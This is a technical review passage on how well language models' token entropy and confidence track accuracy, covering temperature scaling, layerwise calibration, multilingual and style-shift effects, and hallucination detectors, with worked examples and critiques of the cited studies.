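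The drawback of a quantile threshold is that it selects the same share of tokens whether or not anything is wrong. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* computes the quantile separately for each answer, so the same share of tokens is labeled high-entropy in an easy answer as in a difficult one. *ARES* computes it over a whole batch, so difficult answers can contribute more of the high-entropy tokens.

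The share of tokens to use still needs testing. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) scores a reasoning text by its least probable tokens, and compared shares from 5% to 40% across nine models and six benchmarks. Shares of 5% to 15% separated right from wrong answers best, and the paper settled on 10%. It used token probabilities instead of entropy, so this range may not apply to entropy.

A third approach starts from the costs of the two kinds of error. Suppose a needless intervention costs a and a missed error costs b. If the probability of an error is r, intervening is worthwhile when r × b is greater than (1 − r) × a, or

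r > a / (a + b)

If missing an error is four times as bad as intervening needlessly, the system should intervene when the probability of error, r, is above 0.2. For a calibrated model choosing between two tokens, this corresponds to an entropy cut-off of 0.5 nats, since the less likely token then has a probability of 0.2. If missing an error is eight times as bad, the cut-off would be about 0.5 bits. With more tokens or poor calibration, the same entropy can correspond to many different error rates, so one has to measure the error rate at each level of entropy before choosing a cut-off.

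*SpecDec++* proves that the best policy in speculative decoding is to stop drafting when the probability of a rejection exceeds a threshold. Entropy is therefore useful to the extent that it predicts rejection, and a trained predictor may do this better.

*Speeding up Speculative Decoding via Sequential Approximate Verification* (2025) shows how the two kinds of error affect a draft. A small verifier accepts good tokens at a rate of u and bad tokens at a rate of w. If the next r tokens are good and all later ones are bad, the average number of tokens drafted before the first rejection, including the rejected token, is

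(1 − u^r) / (1 − u) + u^r / (1 − w)

Suppose r is 5. A lenient verifier with a u of 0.9 and a w of 0.3 accepts an average of 3.7 good tokens and 0.25 bad ones per draft. A strict verifier with a u of 0.8 and a w of 0.1 accepts 2.7 good tokens and 0.04 bad ones. The lenient verifier accepts one more good token and about 0.2 more bad ones per draft, so it is better only if the harm from accepting a bad token is less than about five times the benefit of accepting a good one.

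## Whether confidence at the final layer matches accuracy

How often a model's answers are right determines whether its final-layer entropy is too low or too high. Suppose a model answers 100 two-option questions, gives its chosen option a probability of 0.95 each time, and gets 80 right. All the answers fall into one bin, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15.

A probability of 0.95 means a logit gap of ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, and a probability of 0.80 means a gap of ln 4, or 1.39. Dividing the logits by 2.12 therefore lowers the confidence to 0.80 and the ECE to zero. The entropy of each answer rises from 0.20 to 0.50 nats, but the answers stay the same.

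Calibrating the model raises its entropy in this example, but calibrating an underconfident model lowers it. If a model gives each answer a probability of only 0.60 and also gets 80 right, dividing its logits by 0.29 raises its confidence to 0.80 and lowers its entropy from 0.67 to 0.50 nats.

| Model | Confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Entropy (nats) | Log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
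| The same at a temperature of 2.12 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Underconfident | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| The same at a temperature of 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

### Fitting the temperature

This repair is called temperature scaling. It uses the temperature T that gives the lowest average log loss on a set of questions that have known answers and weren't in the model's training data.

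With c = 1/T, the loss on one question is ln Z − c × z_y, where z_y is the logit of the right answer and Z is the softmax's denominator. The derivative of this loss with respect to c is E[z] − z_y, where E[z] is the average logit weighted by the model's probabilities. At the best temperature, these derivatives sum to zero over the whole set, so the average of E[z] equals the average of z_y. Normally only one temperature satisfies this, because E[z] rises with c while z_y stays fixed.

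Entropy is ln Z − c × E[z], the same as the loss except that E[z] replaces z_y. These two terms are equal on average at the fitted temperature, so the model's average entropy on these questions equals its average log loss, as the table shows. This resembles entropy calibration, but it compares entropy and loss on given questions rather than on text the model has generated.

In practice, people often choose a temperature by trying many values. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, tried 60 temperatures between 0.05 and 5 and then searched more finely around the best one, using 15,000 held-out questions.

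A fitted temperature is different from the temperature setting in a chatbot or API. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) points out that users mostly adjust that setting by hand to make text more or less varied. Someone who sets it to 0.7 sharpens every distribution without checking whether any answers are correct. A temperature of 2.12 can give well-calibrated probabilities for multiple-choice answers but still produce gibberish when used to sample text.

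### Where a single temperature fails

A single temperature moves every answer's confidence in the same direction, so it can't correct overconfidence on some answers and underconfidence on others. Suppose one model answers both sets of 100 questions from the table, with a confidence of 0.95 on the first set and 0.60 on the second. The temperature with the lowest log loss over all 200 questions is about 1.83. It lowers the overconfident answers to 0.83, close to their accuracy of 0.80, but it also lowers the underconfident ones from 0.60 to 0.56, further from their accuracy. The overall ECE falls only from 0.175 to 0.139.

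Temperature also can't raise the rank of a token that the model ranks too low. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) compared temperature with fine-tuning as ways to make a model's samples match a target distribution. Even with the best temperature for each prompt, chosen after seeing the results, ten of twelve models did worse than both of their fine-tuned versions; the exceptions were the two smallest. In most models, the share of valid outputs also collapsed at temperatures above 1.5.

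With only two options, no temperature can bring the chosen option's probability below 0.5, so a model that is right on fewer than half of a set of such questions remains overconfident on that set at every temperature.

### How confidence changes in the last layers

Joshi and colleagues found a correction inside the network similar to temperature scaling, which corrects confidence after the model has run. They tested Phi-2, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on about 14,000 MMLU questions from 57 subjects. Each prompt gave four options in random order, included no solved examples and ended with "Answer:". They used the logit lens to compute accuracy and ECE at each layer.

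| Model | Accuracy starts to rise (layer) | Accuracy levels off | ECE rises | ECE falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 22 | 25–26 | 26–28 | 29–31 |
| Llama-2-7B | 24 | 27 | 25–27 | 28–31 |
| Llama-3-8B | 15 | 17 | 25–28 | 28–31 |
| Mistral-7B | 16–17 | 24 | 24–28 | 28–31 |

In all four models, confidence rose above accuracy and then fell back towards it in the last few layers, while accuracy hardly changed. Joshi and colleagues call this the confidence correction phase. Llama-3-8B's accuracy levelled off eight layers before its ECE began to rise, so the overshoot doesn't follow directly from settling on an answer. In Llama-2-7B the two stages overlap, so part of the change in ECE may come from the change in accuracy.

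The phase was clear only on MMLU. The researchers also tried grammar, cause-and-effect, film-review and TruthfulQA questions, but on these Phi-2's accuracy kept rising gradually through the late layers, so it is hard to tell whether ECE fell because the confidence improved or because the answers did.

Part of the overshoot may come from the logit lens, which is less reliable before the last layer. This doesn't affect the ECE at the last layer.

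Joshi and colleagues then looked for the cause of this correction. Entropy neurons write along directions that the unembedding matrix maps close to zero, so the researchers removed the smallest 5%, 10% and 15% of singular values from Phi-2's unembedding matrix. Accuracy hardly changed. ECE shifted slightly, but in the middle layers it rose in some cases and fell in others, so this test doesn't link the correction to those directions.

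Next they computed a "calibration direction" from the changes that Phi-2's last three layers make to the residual stream:

c = ⅓ × (c₂₉ + c₃₀ + c₃₁), with c_i = (A_i − A_{i−1}) / ‖A_i − A_{i−1}‖

Here A_i is the residual-stream vector after layer i. Dividing by the length gives each layer's change equal weight. Adding a positive multiple of c to the residual stream during a new run lowered Phi-2's ECE and its maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any one bin, without reducing accuracy. The paper plots these drops but doesn't state their size. A direction computed from humanities questions also worked on the other MMLU subjects and on TruthfulQA.

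The same procedure gave no consistent improvement in Mistral or either Llama model. Even for Phi-2, the result needs a comparison with random directions, which the paper doesn't report. Adding almost any long vector before the final normalisation shrinks the part that produces the logits, and this alone would reduce overconfidence. The evidence for a correction phase is therefore stronger than the evidence for a special direction that controls it.

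For English MMLU questions, these results support reading confidence from the last layer. Stopping Phi-2 at layer 28 would nearly match its final-layer accuracy, but its confidence is least reliable at that layer.

### Languages other than English

The last layer is a less obvious choice for measuring confidence in languages other than English. Zhou and colleagues tested eight model families, mostly with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on MMMLU, a human translation of MMLU. They used 1,000 questions in each of 15 languages, with eight solved examples in the prompt. The table shows the last layer's ECE in percent.

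| Model | English | Average of 14 other languages |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 | 4.6 | 23.1 |
| DeepSeek | 9.1 | 26.2 |
| Qwen3 | 12.1 | 13.7 |
| Qwen2.5 | 15.8 | 21.2 |
| Phi | 20.5 | 27.1 |
| Aya | 20.7 | 26.8 |
| Mistral | 23.9 | 34.2 |
| Olmo3 | 28.7 | 27.2 |

English had the lower error in seven of the eight. In five, the 95% confidence intervals for English and the other languages don't overlap. Qwen3, whose training text covers 119 languages, had a smaller gap than Qwen2.5, whose text covers 29. This fits the researchers' view that training centred on English causes the gap, though the two Qwen models also differ in other ways.

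The researchers then measured how much probability each earlier layer gave to the last layer's answer. For English, the ECE of these probabilities fell steadily through to the last layer. For most other languages, it was lowest a few layers earlier. In LLaMA3, which has 32 layers, using layer 29 instead of the last lowered the ECE by more than 13 percentage points for German and more than 16 for Hindi.

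Joshi and colleagues found that ECE rose and then fell across the layers of Llama-3-8B, while Zhou and colleagues found that it fell steadily for English. The two studies measured different things, since Joshi and colleagues scored each layer's own answer. The studies also used different versions of the model and different prompts. Both found that, for English, the last layer is better calibrated than the ones just before it.

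Zhou and colleagues used the intermediate layers to build better confidence estimates. For each language, their method, LACE, uses held-out questions to pick the layers that are better calibrated than the last one, then averages those layers' probabilities. The table shows the ECE in percent on separate test questions.

| Source of the confidence | LLaMA3 | Aya |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 22.4 | 24.4 |
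| Last layer, one temperature for all languages | 23.4 | 15.4 |
| Best single layer for all languages | 14.3 | 17.6 |
| LACE | 6.0 | 11.4 |
| LACE, with a temperature for each language | 4.3 | 4.9 |

A single temperature helped Aya because Aya was overconfident in every language, with an average confidence of 77% and an accuracy of 49%. It didn't help LLaMA3, which was well calibrated in English but underconfident to different degrees in many other languages. LLaMA3's expected calibration error (ECE) rose slightly, which can happen because the temperature is fitted to minimise log loss, not ECE.

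The comparison leaves out an obvious alternative, fitting a temperature for each language at the last layer. Without it, we can't tell how much of LACE's advantage comes from the intermediate layers and how much from treating the languages separately.

Some of LLaMA3's figures also need checking. Zhou and colleagues define confidence as the highest of four probabilities that add up to 1, so it can't be below 25%. Yet they report average confidences of 24.0% for Japanese and 23.2% for Chinese. The calculation must have included tokens other than the answer letters, so some of the apparent underconfidence may be probability that the last layer gave to those tokens.

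The ECE of 41.9% for Chinese is impossible given the other figures. ECE can't exceed the average distance between an answer's confidence and its outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. LLaMA3 got 23.1% of the Chinese questions right, with an average confidence of 22.2% on right answers and 23.6% on wrong ones. The average distance is then

0.231 × 0.778 + 0.769 × 0.236 = 0.36

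Leaving out Chinese lowers LLaMA3's non-English average only to about 22%, but the same mistake may affect other languages too. The finding that English is better calibrated is more trustworthy than the fivefold gap reported for LLaMA3.

### News articles in a different style

Calibration can also disappear when the language stays the same and only the style changes. In *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026) asked LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B whether news articles from three collections were real or fake, without training the models for the task.

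On the original articles, confidence rose too high as the answer formed and then fell in the final layers, the same late correction that Joshi and colleagues had seen. On LUN, which has 1,500 test articles, LLaMA-3 ended with an accuracy of 0.869 and an ECE of only 0.016.

The researchers then used versions of the articles that an earlier study had rewritten to mislead detectors. Fake articles imitated CNN or *The New York Times*, and real ones imitated the tabloids *National Enquirer* or *The Sun*. Pairing each of the first two outlets with each tabloid gave four test sets. The table shows last-layer results on LUN, with averages over the four sets.

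| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, rewritten | ECE, original | ECE, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

On the most harmful of the four sets, accuracy fell to about 0.4, below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. The other two collections showed the same pattern. This makes sense if the models rely heavily on style, because the rewriting gives fake articles the style of real ones and vice versa.

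On LUN, LLaMA-3's average confidence at the last layer was about 0.87 for the original articles and at most about 0.82 for the rewritten ones. The upper bound follows because the gap between average confidence and average accuracy can't exceed the ECE. Confidence hardly changed despite the large drop in accuracy, but Singh and colleagues' statement that the models stayed just as confident, with values near 0.95, is somewhat too strong for LLaMA-3 on this dataset.

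A second experiment changed only the tone. Objective or neutral rewrites changed the ECE by between −0.03 and +0.10 across all models and collections. Sensational or emotional rewrites raised it by 0.22 to 0.40, so tone affected the ECE more than rewriting itself did.

GPT-3.5 wrote all of these versions, so its sensational articles may resemble each other more than human-written ones would. It may also have added exaggerations that made a real article partly false. Singh and colleagues add that unusual text might hurt the models' performance on any task. They say that asking the models for each article's topic would test this.

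Testing calibration on ordinary articles doesn't protect against this problem. LLaMA-3 was so well calibrated on the LUN originals that a temperature fitted to them would have changed almost nothing. Fitting the temperature to the most harmful set wouldn't have been enough either, because temperature scaling can't lower the top answer's share of the probability on two options below 0.5. The final layer's confidence is therefore trustworthy only on text similar to the text it was tested on.

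### Confidence stated in words

A model's output can also include a stated confidence, such as "I am 80% sure". *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes such statements from token probabilities and from behaviour such as hedging or refusing to answer. A model can be well calibrated on one of these and poorly calibrated on another.

Without special training, stated confidence is often uninformative. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Larger models have problems too. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues used the Brier score to evaluate the stated confidence of 15 leading models. The most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated, and several did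 worse than a baseline that guesses at random but correctly states its chance of being right.

Studies disagree about whether stated confidence or token probability is better calibrated. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that the result can depend on how researchers compare the two, even when the answers are the same. The task also matters, as Zhou and colleagues' results for LLaMA3 in English show. They tested the model on factual questions (MKQA) and on school mathematics problems that it solves step by step (MGSM). To measure stated confidence, they averaged the last layer's distribution over the digits 1 to 9.

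| Measure of confidence | ECE on MKQA (%) | ECE on MGSM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of the token probabilities | 13.5 | 18.9 |
| Average gap between the top two tokens | 10.6 | 15.9 |
| Probability of "True" when asked whether the answer is right | 19.2 | 11.0 |
| Confidence stated on a scale of 1 to 9 | 26.9 | 12.8 |

Token probabilities were better calibrated on the factual questions, and stated confidence was better on the mathematics. A likely reason is that most tokens in a written solution are easy to predict from the steps before them, so their average probability stays high even if an early step was wrong.

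Training can make stated confidence much more accurate. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used GRPO with a reward of 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one, where p is the model's stated confidence. This is the RLCR reward written in another form, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The table compares this training with other methods on five sets of factual questions. "Overconfident errors" is the percentage of wrong answers with confidence above 0.5.

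| Method | Exactly right (%) | ECE | Overconfident errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 24.5 | 0.357 | 88.5 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is right | 24.4 | 0.340 | 39.7 |
| One temperature | 24.5 | 0.185 | 69.4 |
| A temperature that depends on the input | 24.5 | 0.166 | 53.4 |
| Supervised training on graded confidence | 21.1 | 0.226 | 7.3 |
| Reinforcement learning with the reward above | 27.4 | 0.036 | 3.2 |

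Scaling with a single temperature halved the expected calibration error (ECE), but more than two-thirds of the wrong answers still had a confidence above 0.5. Reinforcement learning almost eliminated these confident errors and slightly improved the answers.

A low ECE and few overconfident errors don't prove that the trained model can recognise its mistakes. With an accuracy of about 27%, it could get both by stating 27% confidence every time. The Brier score rules this out in a related test, where the trained model was right 35.8% of the time and scored 0.166. Always stating 35.8% would have scored 0.358 × 0.642, or 0.230, so the model must have given higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones.

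Guo and colleagues also compared the model's token distributions before and after training. The distributions changed a lot at the confidence digit but stayed almost the same for the reasoning before it. This suggests that a model can learn to state its confidence accurately without its other token probabilities becoming better calibrated. This kind of training may therefore be of little help to someone who relies on the entropy of the answer's tokens.

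In a second version, the model learned to write a warning marker during its reasoning whenever a step seemed unreliable. Across six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38% to 59%. Both versions were tested only on factual questions, not on programming or longer tasks.

### What ECE can miss

ECE compares averages within each bin, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose a model assigns a confidence of 0.75 to each of 100 history answers, of which 95 are right, and to each of 100 law answers, of which 55 are right. The bin's accuracy is 0.75 and the ECE is zero, although the model is badly underconfident in history and overconfident in law. Computing the ECE separately for each subject reveals these errors, just as separating the languages did for LLaMA3.

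Small samples cause the opposite problem by inflating ECE. Even a perfectly calibrated model rarely gets exactly the expected number of answers right in each bin, and because ECE uses absolute values, these chance differences add up instead of canceling out. If such a model spreads 90 answers evenly over five bins between 0.5 and 1, its ECE will be about 0.07 on average. PolitiFact, the smallest collection in the fake-news study, has 90 test articles, so Mistral's ECE of 0.075 on the originals is not evidence of miscalibration. The rise of 0.255 after rewriting is far too large to be due to chance.

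The number of bins also affects the result, though often only a little. Zhou and colleagues recomputed the calibration errors with 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 bins. With at least 10 bins, LLaMA3's average error for languages other than English stayed between 22.8% and 23.3%, and Aya's between 26.8% and 28.3%.

Reporting log loss or the Brier score next to the ECE is therefore useful. Neither needs bins, and both are better when a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. They can't replace ECE as a measure of calibration alone, because a model can also improve its score by becoming more accurate.

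### From multiple choice to free text

Most of the evidence on final-layer calibration comes from multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single token. Even there, the definition of confidence matters. Joshi and colleagues describe both the top probability over the whole vocabulary and the probabilities of the answer letters. Their early layers were about 25% accurate, which suggests that they used the letters, since the top token from the whole vocabulary would seldom be a letter. In the fake-news study, which used the whole vocabulary, early accuracy was close to zero.

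Confidence is harder to define for free text. If a model gives each token of a 20-token answer a probability of 0.95, the probability of the whole answer is 0.95^20, or about 0.36, while the geometric mean is 0.95. These can't both match the accuracy. The probability of the whole answer also depends on the wording. If the right answer is Paris, and "Paris" has a probability of 0.5 and "It's Paris" has 0.45, the model gives the right answer a total of 0.95 but its most likely phrasing only 0.5.

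For this reason, *The Well-Tempered Classifier* separates the calibration of next-token predictions from the calibration of answers to questions. It reports that both are fairly good after pretraining, but that reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning can make calibration worse. A multiple-choice test measures the probability of a letter immediately after the question, so it doesn't cover cases where the model first writes several hundred tokens of reasoning and then repeats its conclusion as the answer.

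Zhou and colleagues' tests on free text partly support extending their results. With confidence measured as the geometric mean of token probabilities, LLaMA3's ECE was 13.5% in English and 33.9% in other languages on MKQA, and 18.9% and 42.9% on MGSM. The team also chose layers on one part of the data and tested them on the rest, over 20 random splits. LACE lowered the average ECE for languages other than English from 38.4% to 19.3% on MGSM, but only from 25.7% to 21.1% on MKQA. For English, it raised the ECE by about 3 percentage points on both.

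## How well entropy separates right answers from wrong ones

Some uses of entropy don't need calibrated probabilities. Someone with time to check only ten of 100 answers can start with the highest-entropy ones, which works as long as wrong answers tend to have higher entropy than right ones. This can be true even if the model's confidence is far from its accuracy, and it can be false even if the two match.

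AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the usual measure of how well entropy ranks wrong answers above right ones. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is chance, and a value below 0.5 means that wrong answers tend to have lower entropy than right ones.

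Suppose a model answers five questions with two options each.

| Answer | Confidence | Entropy (nats) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.06 | Right |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.10 | Right |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.13 | Right |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.20 | Wrong |
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.25 | Wrong |

Pairing each of the three right answers with each of the two wrong ones gives six pairs. The wrong answer has the higher entropy in all six, so the AUROC is 1. But the average confidence is 0.96 and the accuracy is only 0.60, which gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.36. If answer 3 were wrong and answer 4 right, the wrong answer would have the higher entropy in only five of the six pairs, and the AUROC would be 0.83.

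A model that gave all five answers a confidence of 0.60 and got three right would have an ECE of zero. Its AUROC would be 0.5, because all the entropies would be equal.

AUROC also doesn't depend on how common errors are, but the usefulness of a warning does. Suppose a cut-off flags 70% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones. If half of all answers are wrong, 70% of the flagged answers are errors. If only one answer in 20 is wrong, that share falls to 11%. Many published tests use equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so the same AUROC can mean many more false alarms in practice if errors are rarer.

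### Confident errors and false alarms

Entropy doesn't depend on which token gets which probability, so a confident wrong answer can have exactly the same entropy as a confident right one. When it does, no entropy cut-off can flag the wrong answer without also flagging the right one.

For some kinds of question, errors even have lower entropy than right answers. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, found this for citations. They explain that a model can easily continue the standard format with an invented name and year, whereas a real reference requires specific details that are harder to predict.

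They also warn that refusals such as "I don't know" have low entropy, and argue that entropy will get worse at detecting dishonesty as models learn to refuse more often. That doesn't quite follow, because an honest refusal and a correct answer should both get a low error score, so it does no harm if both have low entropy. The overlap matters only if someone uses entropy to tell which questions have answers.

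Entropy gives false alarms when the right answer can be worded in several ways. Asked who wrote *Hamlet*, a model that names Shakespeare every time might still start with "Shakespeare", "William" or "It", so the entropy of the first token is high.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed in 2023, is one way to reduce these false alarms. As Mason and Anand describe it, the method samples several answers to the same question and groups them by meaning. In the simplest version, the share of samples in each group serves as its probability P(C), and the entropy is

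H = −Σ P(C) ln P(C)

with the sum running over groups instead of tokens. Suppose ten samples contain "Shakespeare" four times, "William Shakespeare" three times, "It was Shakespeare" twice and "Marlowe" once. Treating every wording as a separate answer gives an entropy of 1.28 nats. Grouping them by meaning leaves a 90/10 split, with an entropy of 0.33 nats.

Sampling ten answers and grouping them by meaning takes much more computation than final-layer entropy, which needs only one answer. Generating the answers takes about ten times as much computation, and comparing every pair to see which mean the same takes 45 judgements. Comparing each new answer with only one member of each group takes fewer. Ten samples also give only a rough estimate, because an answer with a probability of 5% will be missing from all ten about 60% of the time.

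Semantic entropy doesn't catch every confident error, since it is zero if all ten samples wrongly name Marlowe. Mason and Anand also object that the grouping relies on generated text, which training can change without making the answers more honest. They regard semantic entropy as a complement to token entropy, since it measures whether answers agree and token entropy measures the spread behind a single answer.

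### Token entropy compared with clues in the text

Mason and Anand tested whether token entropy reveals more than the text alone. They asked four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters the same 200 questions. Half the questions had factual answers, and half asked about things such as invented people, fictional diseases and future events.

Token entropy reached an AUROC of 0.757 across all four models. Answer length reached 0.63, since invented answers tended to be longer, and no combination of text features exceeded 0.70. The models' stated confidence scored 0.28 to 0.36, so wrong answers usually came with higher stated confidence than right ones. Reversing the scale would give 0.64 to 0.72, so stated confidence did contain information about correctness.

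The researchers then simulated a system that checks 10%, 20% or 30% of its outputs and withdraws any invented answer it finds. Without checks, accuracy was 75.8%. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, for different ways of choosing which outputs to check.

| Basis for choosing | 10% checked | 20% checked | 30% checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 79.2 | 82.8 | 87.6 |
| Token entropy | 81.7 | 86.7 | 90.2 |
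| Token entropy, with a lookup for citations | 81.1 | 87.7 | 91.8 |

The paper doesn't include random checks, but checking a random 30% would find about 30% of the errors and raise accuracy to roughly 83%. Checking by entropy therefore raised accuracy about 7 points more than random checks would, and checking by length, which takes no extra computation to measure, provided more than half of that gain.

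The questions also favour a signal of this kind, because telling a question about Paris from one about an invented disease is easier than telling right from wrong answers to ordinary questions. The labels seem fairly reliable, as a human checker agreed with 75 of 80 in a sample, although the checker was one of the researchers. In a further test on five larger or newer models, for which only the five most probable tokens were available, the AUROC for telling answerable from unanswerable questions ranged from 0.65 to 0.88.

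Mason and Anand also offer a proof that nobody who sees only text can reliably verify honesty. In their example, a question asks about a Dr. Yamamoto's study, which may or may not exist. If the model is given only the question, its answer and token probabilities must be the same in both cases, so exporting the entropy wouldn't help either. Entropy can help in practice because models have usually been trained on more text about real studies than about invented ones.

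In the GRPO runs by Jin and colleagues, reinforcement learning raised the probabilities of tokens in both right and wrong answers and narrowed the gap between them. It is therefore too strong to claim that standard training can't change entropy without affecting correctness, which would make entropy harder to fake than text.

### Detectors that read every layer

Several detectors also use earlier layers, which they read with the logit lens or a similar method. *TriLens* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) applies the lens to three vectors in each layer: the attention output, the feed-forward (MLP) output, and the residual stream after both. It keeps only the entropy of each reading, so a model with 28 layers yields 84 numbers per answer. A small neural network, trained on labelled examples, uses these numbers to predict whether the answer is wrong.

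The tests covered three models and four sets of questions, HaluEval, SQuAD2.0, HotpotQA and TriviaQA, each with about 10,000 examples, half of them labelled as wrong answers. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the four sets. ICR Probe is an earlier detector that tracks how each layer changes the residual stream.

| Model | Average token entropy | ICR Probe | Residual-stream entropy, all layers | TriLens |
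|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.91 |

On average, TriLens scored 0.23 higher than token entropy averaged across the answer. This gap exaggerates the contribution of earlier layers, because the average is a weak way to use the final layer. The study also reports the best single layer for each of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. In four of them, the best layer was the final one, and its entropy alone scored between 0.72 and 0.86, compared with 0.59 to 0.69 for the average. TriLens added only 0.05 to 0.16 to those final-layer scores. In the other eight, TriLens beat the best single layer by 0.11 to 0.27, so it beat the final layer by at least that much.

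Training accounts for some of the remaining gain. TriLens learned from thousands of labelled answers to similar questions, while a single entropy value needs no training. When trained on one dataset and tested on another, TriLens averaged an AUROC of 0.85, still well above ICR Probe's 0.74.

The study also reports inconsistent figures. TriLens has an average AUROC of 0.91 in the main results but 0.87 in a check described as using the same protocol. In that check, the neural network did slightly worse than a simple linear classifier, although elsewhere the paper reports it doing about 3 points better. The ranking of the methods hardly changes, but the exact gain is uncertain.

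The same tests included semantic entropy probes, which try to estimate semantic entropy from a model's internal vectors instead of from several sampled answers. The probes beat average token entropy in only five of the 12 cases, but this result doesn't test semantic entropy itself.

In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) gave a classifier more than the entropy at each layer. It also used the rank of the token the model eventually produced, that token's negative log probability, and whether it belonged to the smallest group of tokens holding 50%, 90%, 95% or 99% of the probability. The classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. They tested six models with 3 to 13 billion parameters on TriviaQA and MMLU, and compared the classifier with each model's own confidence rating from 0 to 100.

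| Model | TriviaQA, stated confidence | TriviaQA, logit lens | MMLU, stated confidence | MMLU, logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

These are AUROCs, and the stated confidence is what the model gave after seeing its own answer. Stated confidence mostly did a weak job of separating right answers from wrong ones, but it was never clearly higher for the wrong ones. The reversal that Mason and Anand found may therefore come from their questions about invented things.

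The classifier's accuracy is less impressive than its AUROC. For Gemma on TriviaQA, it judged 77.4% of answers correctly, but labelling every answer as right would have scored 73.5%.

In every model the study tested, the final layer's entropy and the negative log probability of the chosen token were the most useful individual features. But a classifier that used only the earlier layers had a higher AUROC than one that used only the final layer, also in every model. Both results can hold because dozens of weaker features can together contain more information than a few strong ones.

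*MICE for CATs* (Subramani, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) studied tool calls, the commands a model writes to operate other software. At each layer, the MICE method takes the most probable token at every position to form a preliminary version of the command, then measures how similar this is to the final command. The idea is that a command that took shape gradually is more trustworthy than one that changed sharply in the last few layers. A classifier combines these similarities with the model's raw confidence (the product of the command's token probabilities), without using entropy.

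MICE was trained on 1,500 commands for 50 tools and tested on 750 others. The comparison methods use labelled examples, but not earlier layers, to correct the raw confidence. The table shows a smoothed version of ECE that doesn't need bins.

| Model | Raw confidence | Corrected confidence | MICE, logistic regression | MICE, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 0.184 | 0.039 | 0.037 | 0.040 |
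| Llama3.1-8B | 0.229 | 0.032 | 0.050 | 0.032 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 0.312 | 0.027 | 0.025 | 0.041 |

Correcting the final layer's confidence removed most of the calibration error, and earlier layers added almost nothing. They helped in a different test, which gave one point for running a right command, nothing for running no command, and a penalty for running a wrong one. With a penalty of one-ninth of a point, the random-forest version of MICE matched the best corrected confidence for one model and beat it by less than 0.01 points per command for the other two. Its lead was larger with penalties of one or nine points, where picking out the wrong commands matters more. Subramani and colleagues didn't report AUROC or compare MICE with final-layer entropy, so its gain can't be compared with that of TriLens.

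### True and false statements in eight languages

The same entropies can have very different calibration errors depending on how researchers process them. *Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) tested models from the Qwen3, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families on about 6,000 true and false statements, translated into eight languages. It scored each statement by its entropy, with and without an adjustment for length.

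| Language | ECE, entropy | ECE, length-adjusted | AUROC, entropy | AUROC, length-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| French | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| German | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Hindi | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Italian | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Portuguese | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Spanish | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Thai | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

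Adjusting for length more than halved the average ECE, from 0.31 to 0.14, but hardly changed the AUROC. Both versions also had worse Brier scores, 0.35 and 0.27, than the 0.25 that would come from giving every statement a confidence of 0.5.

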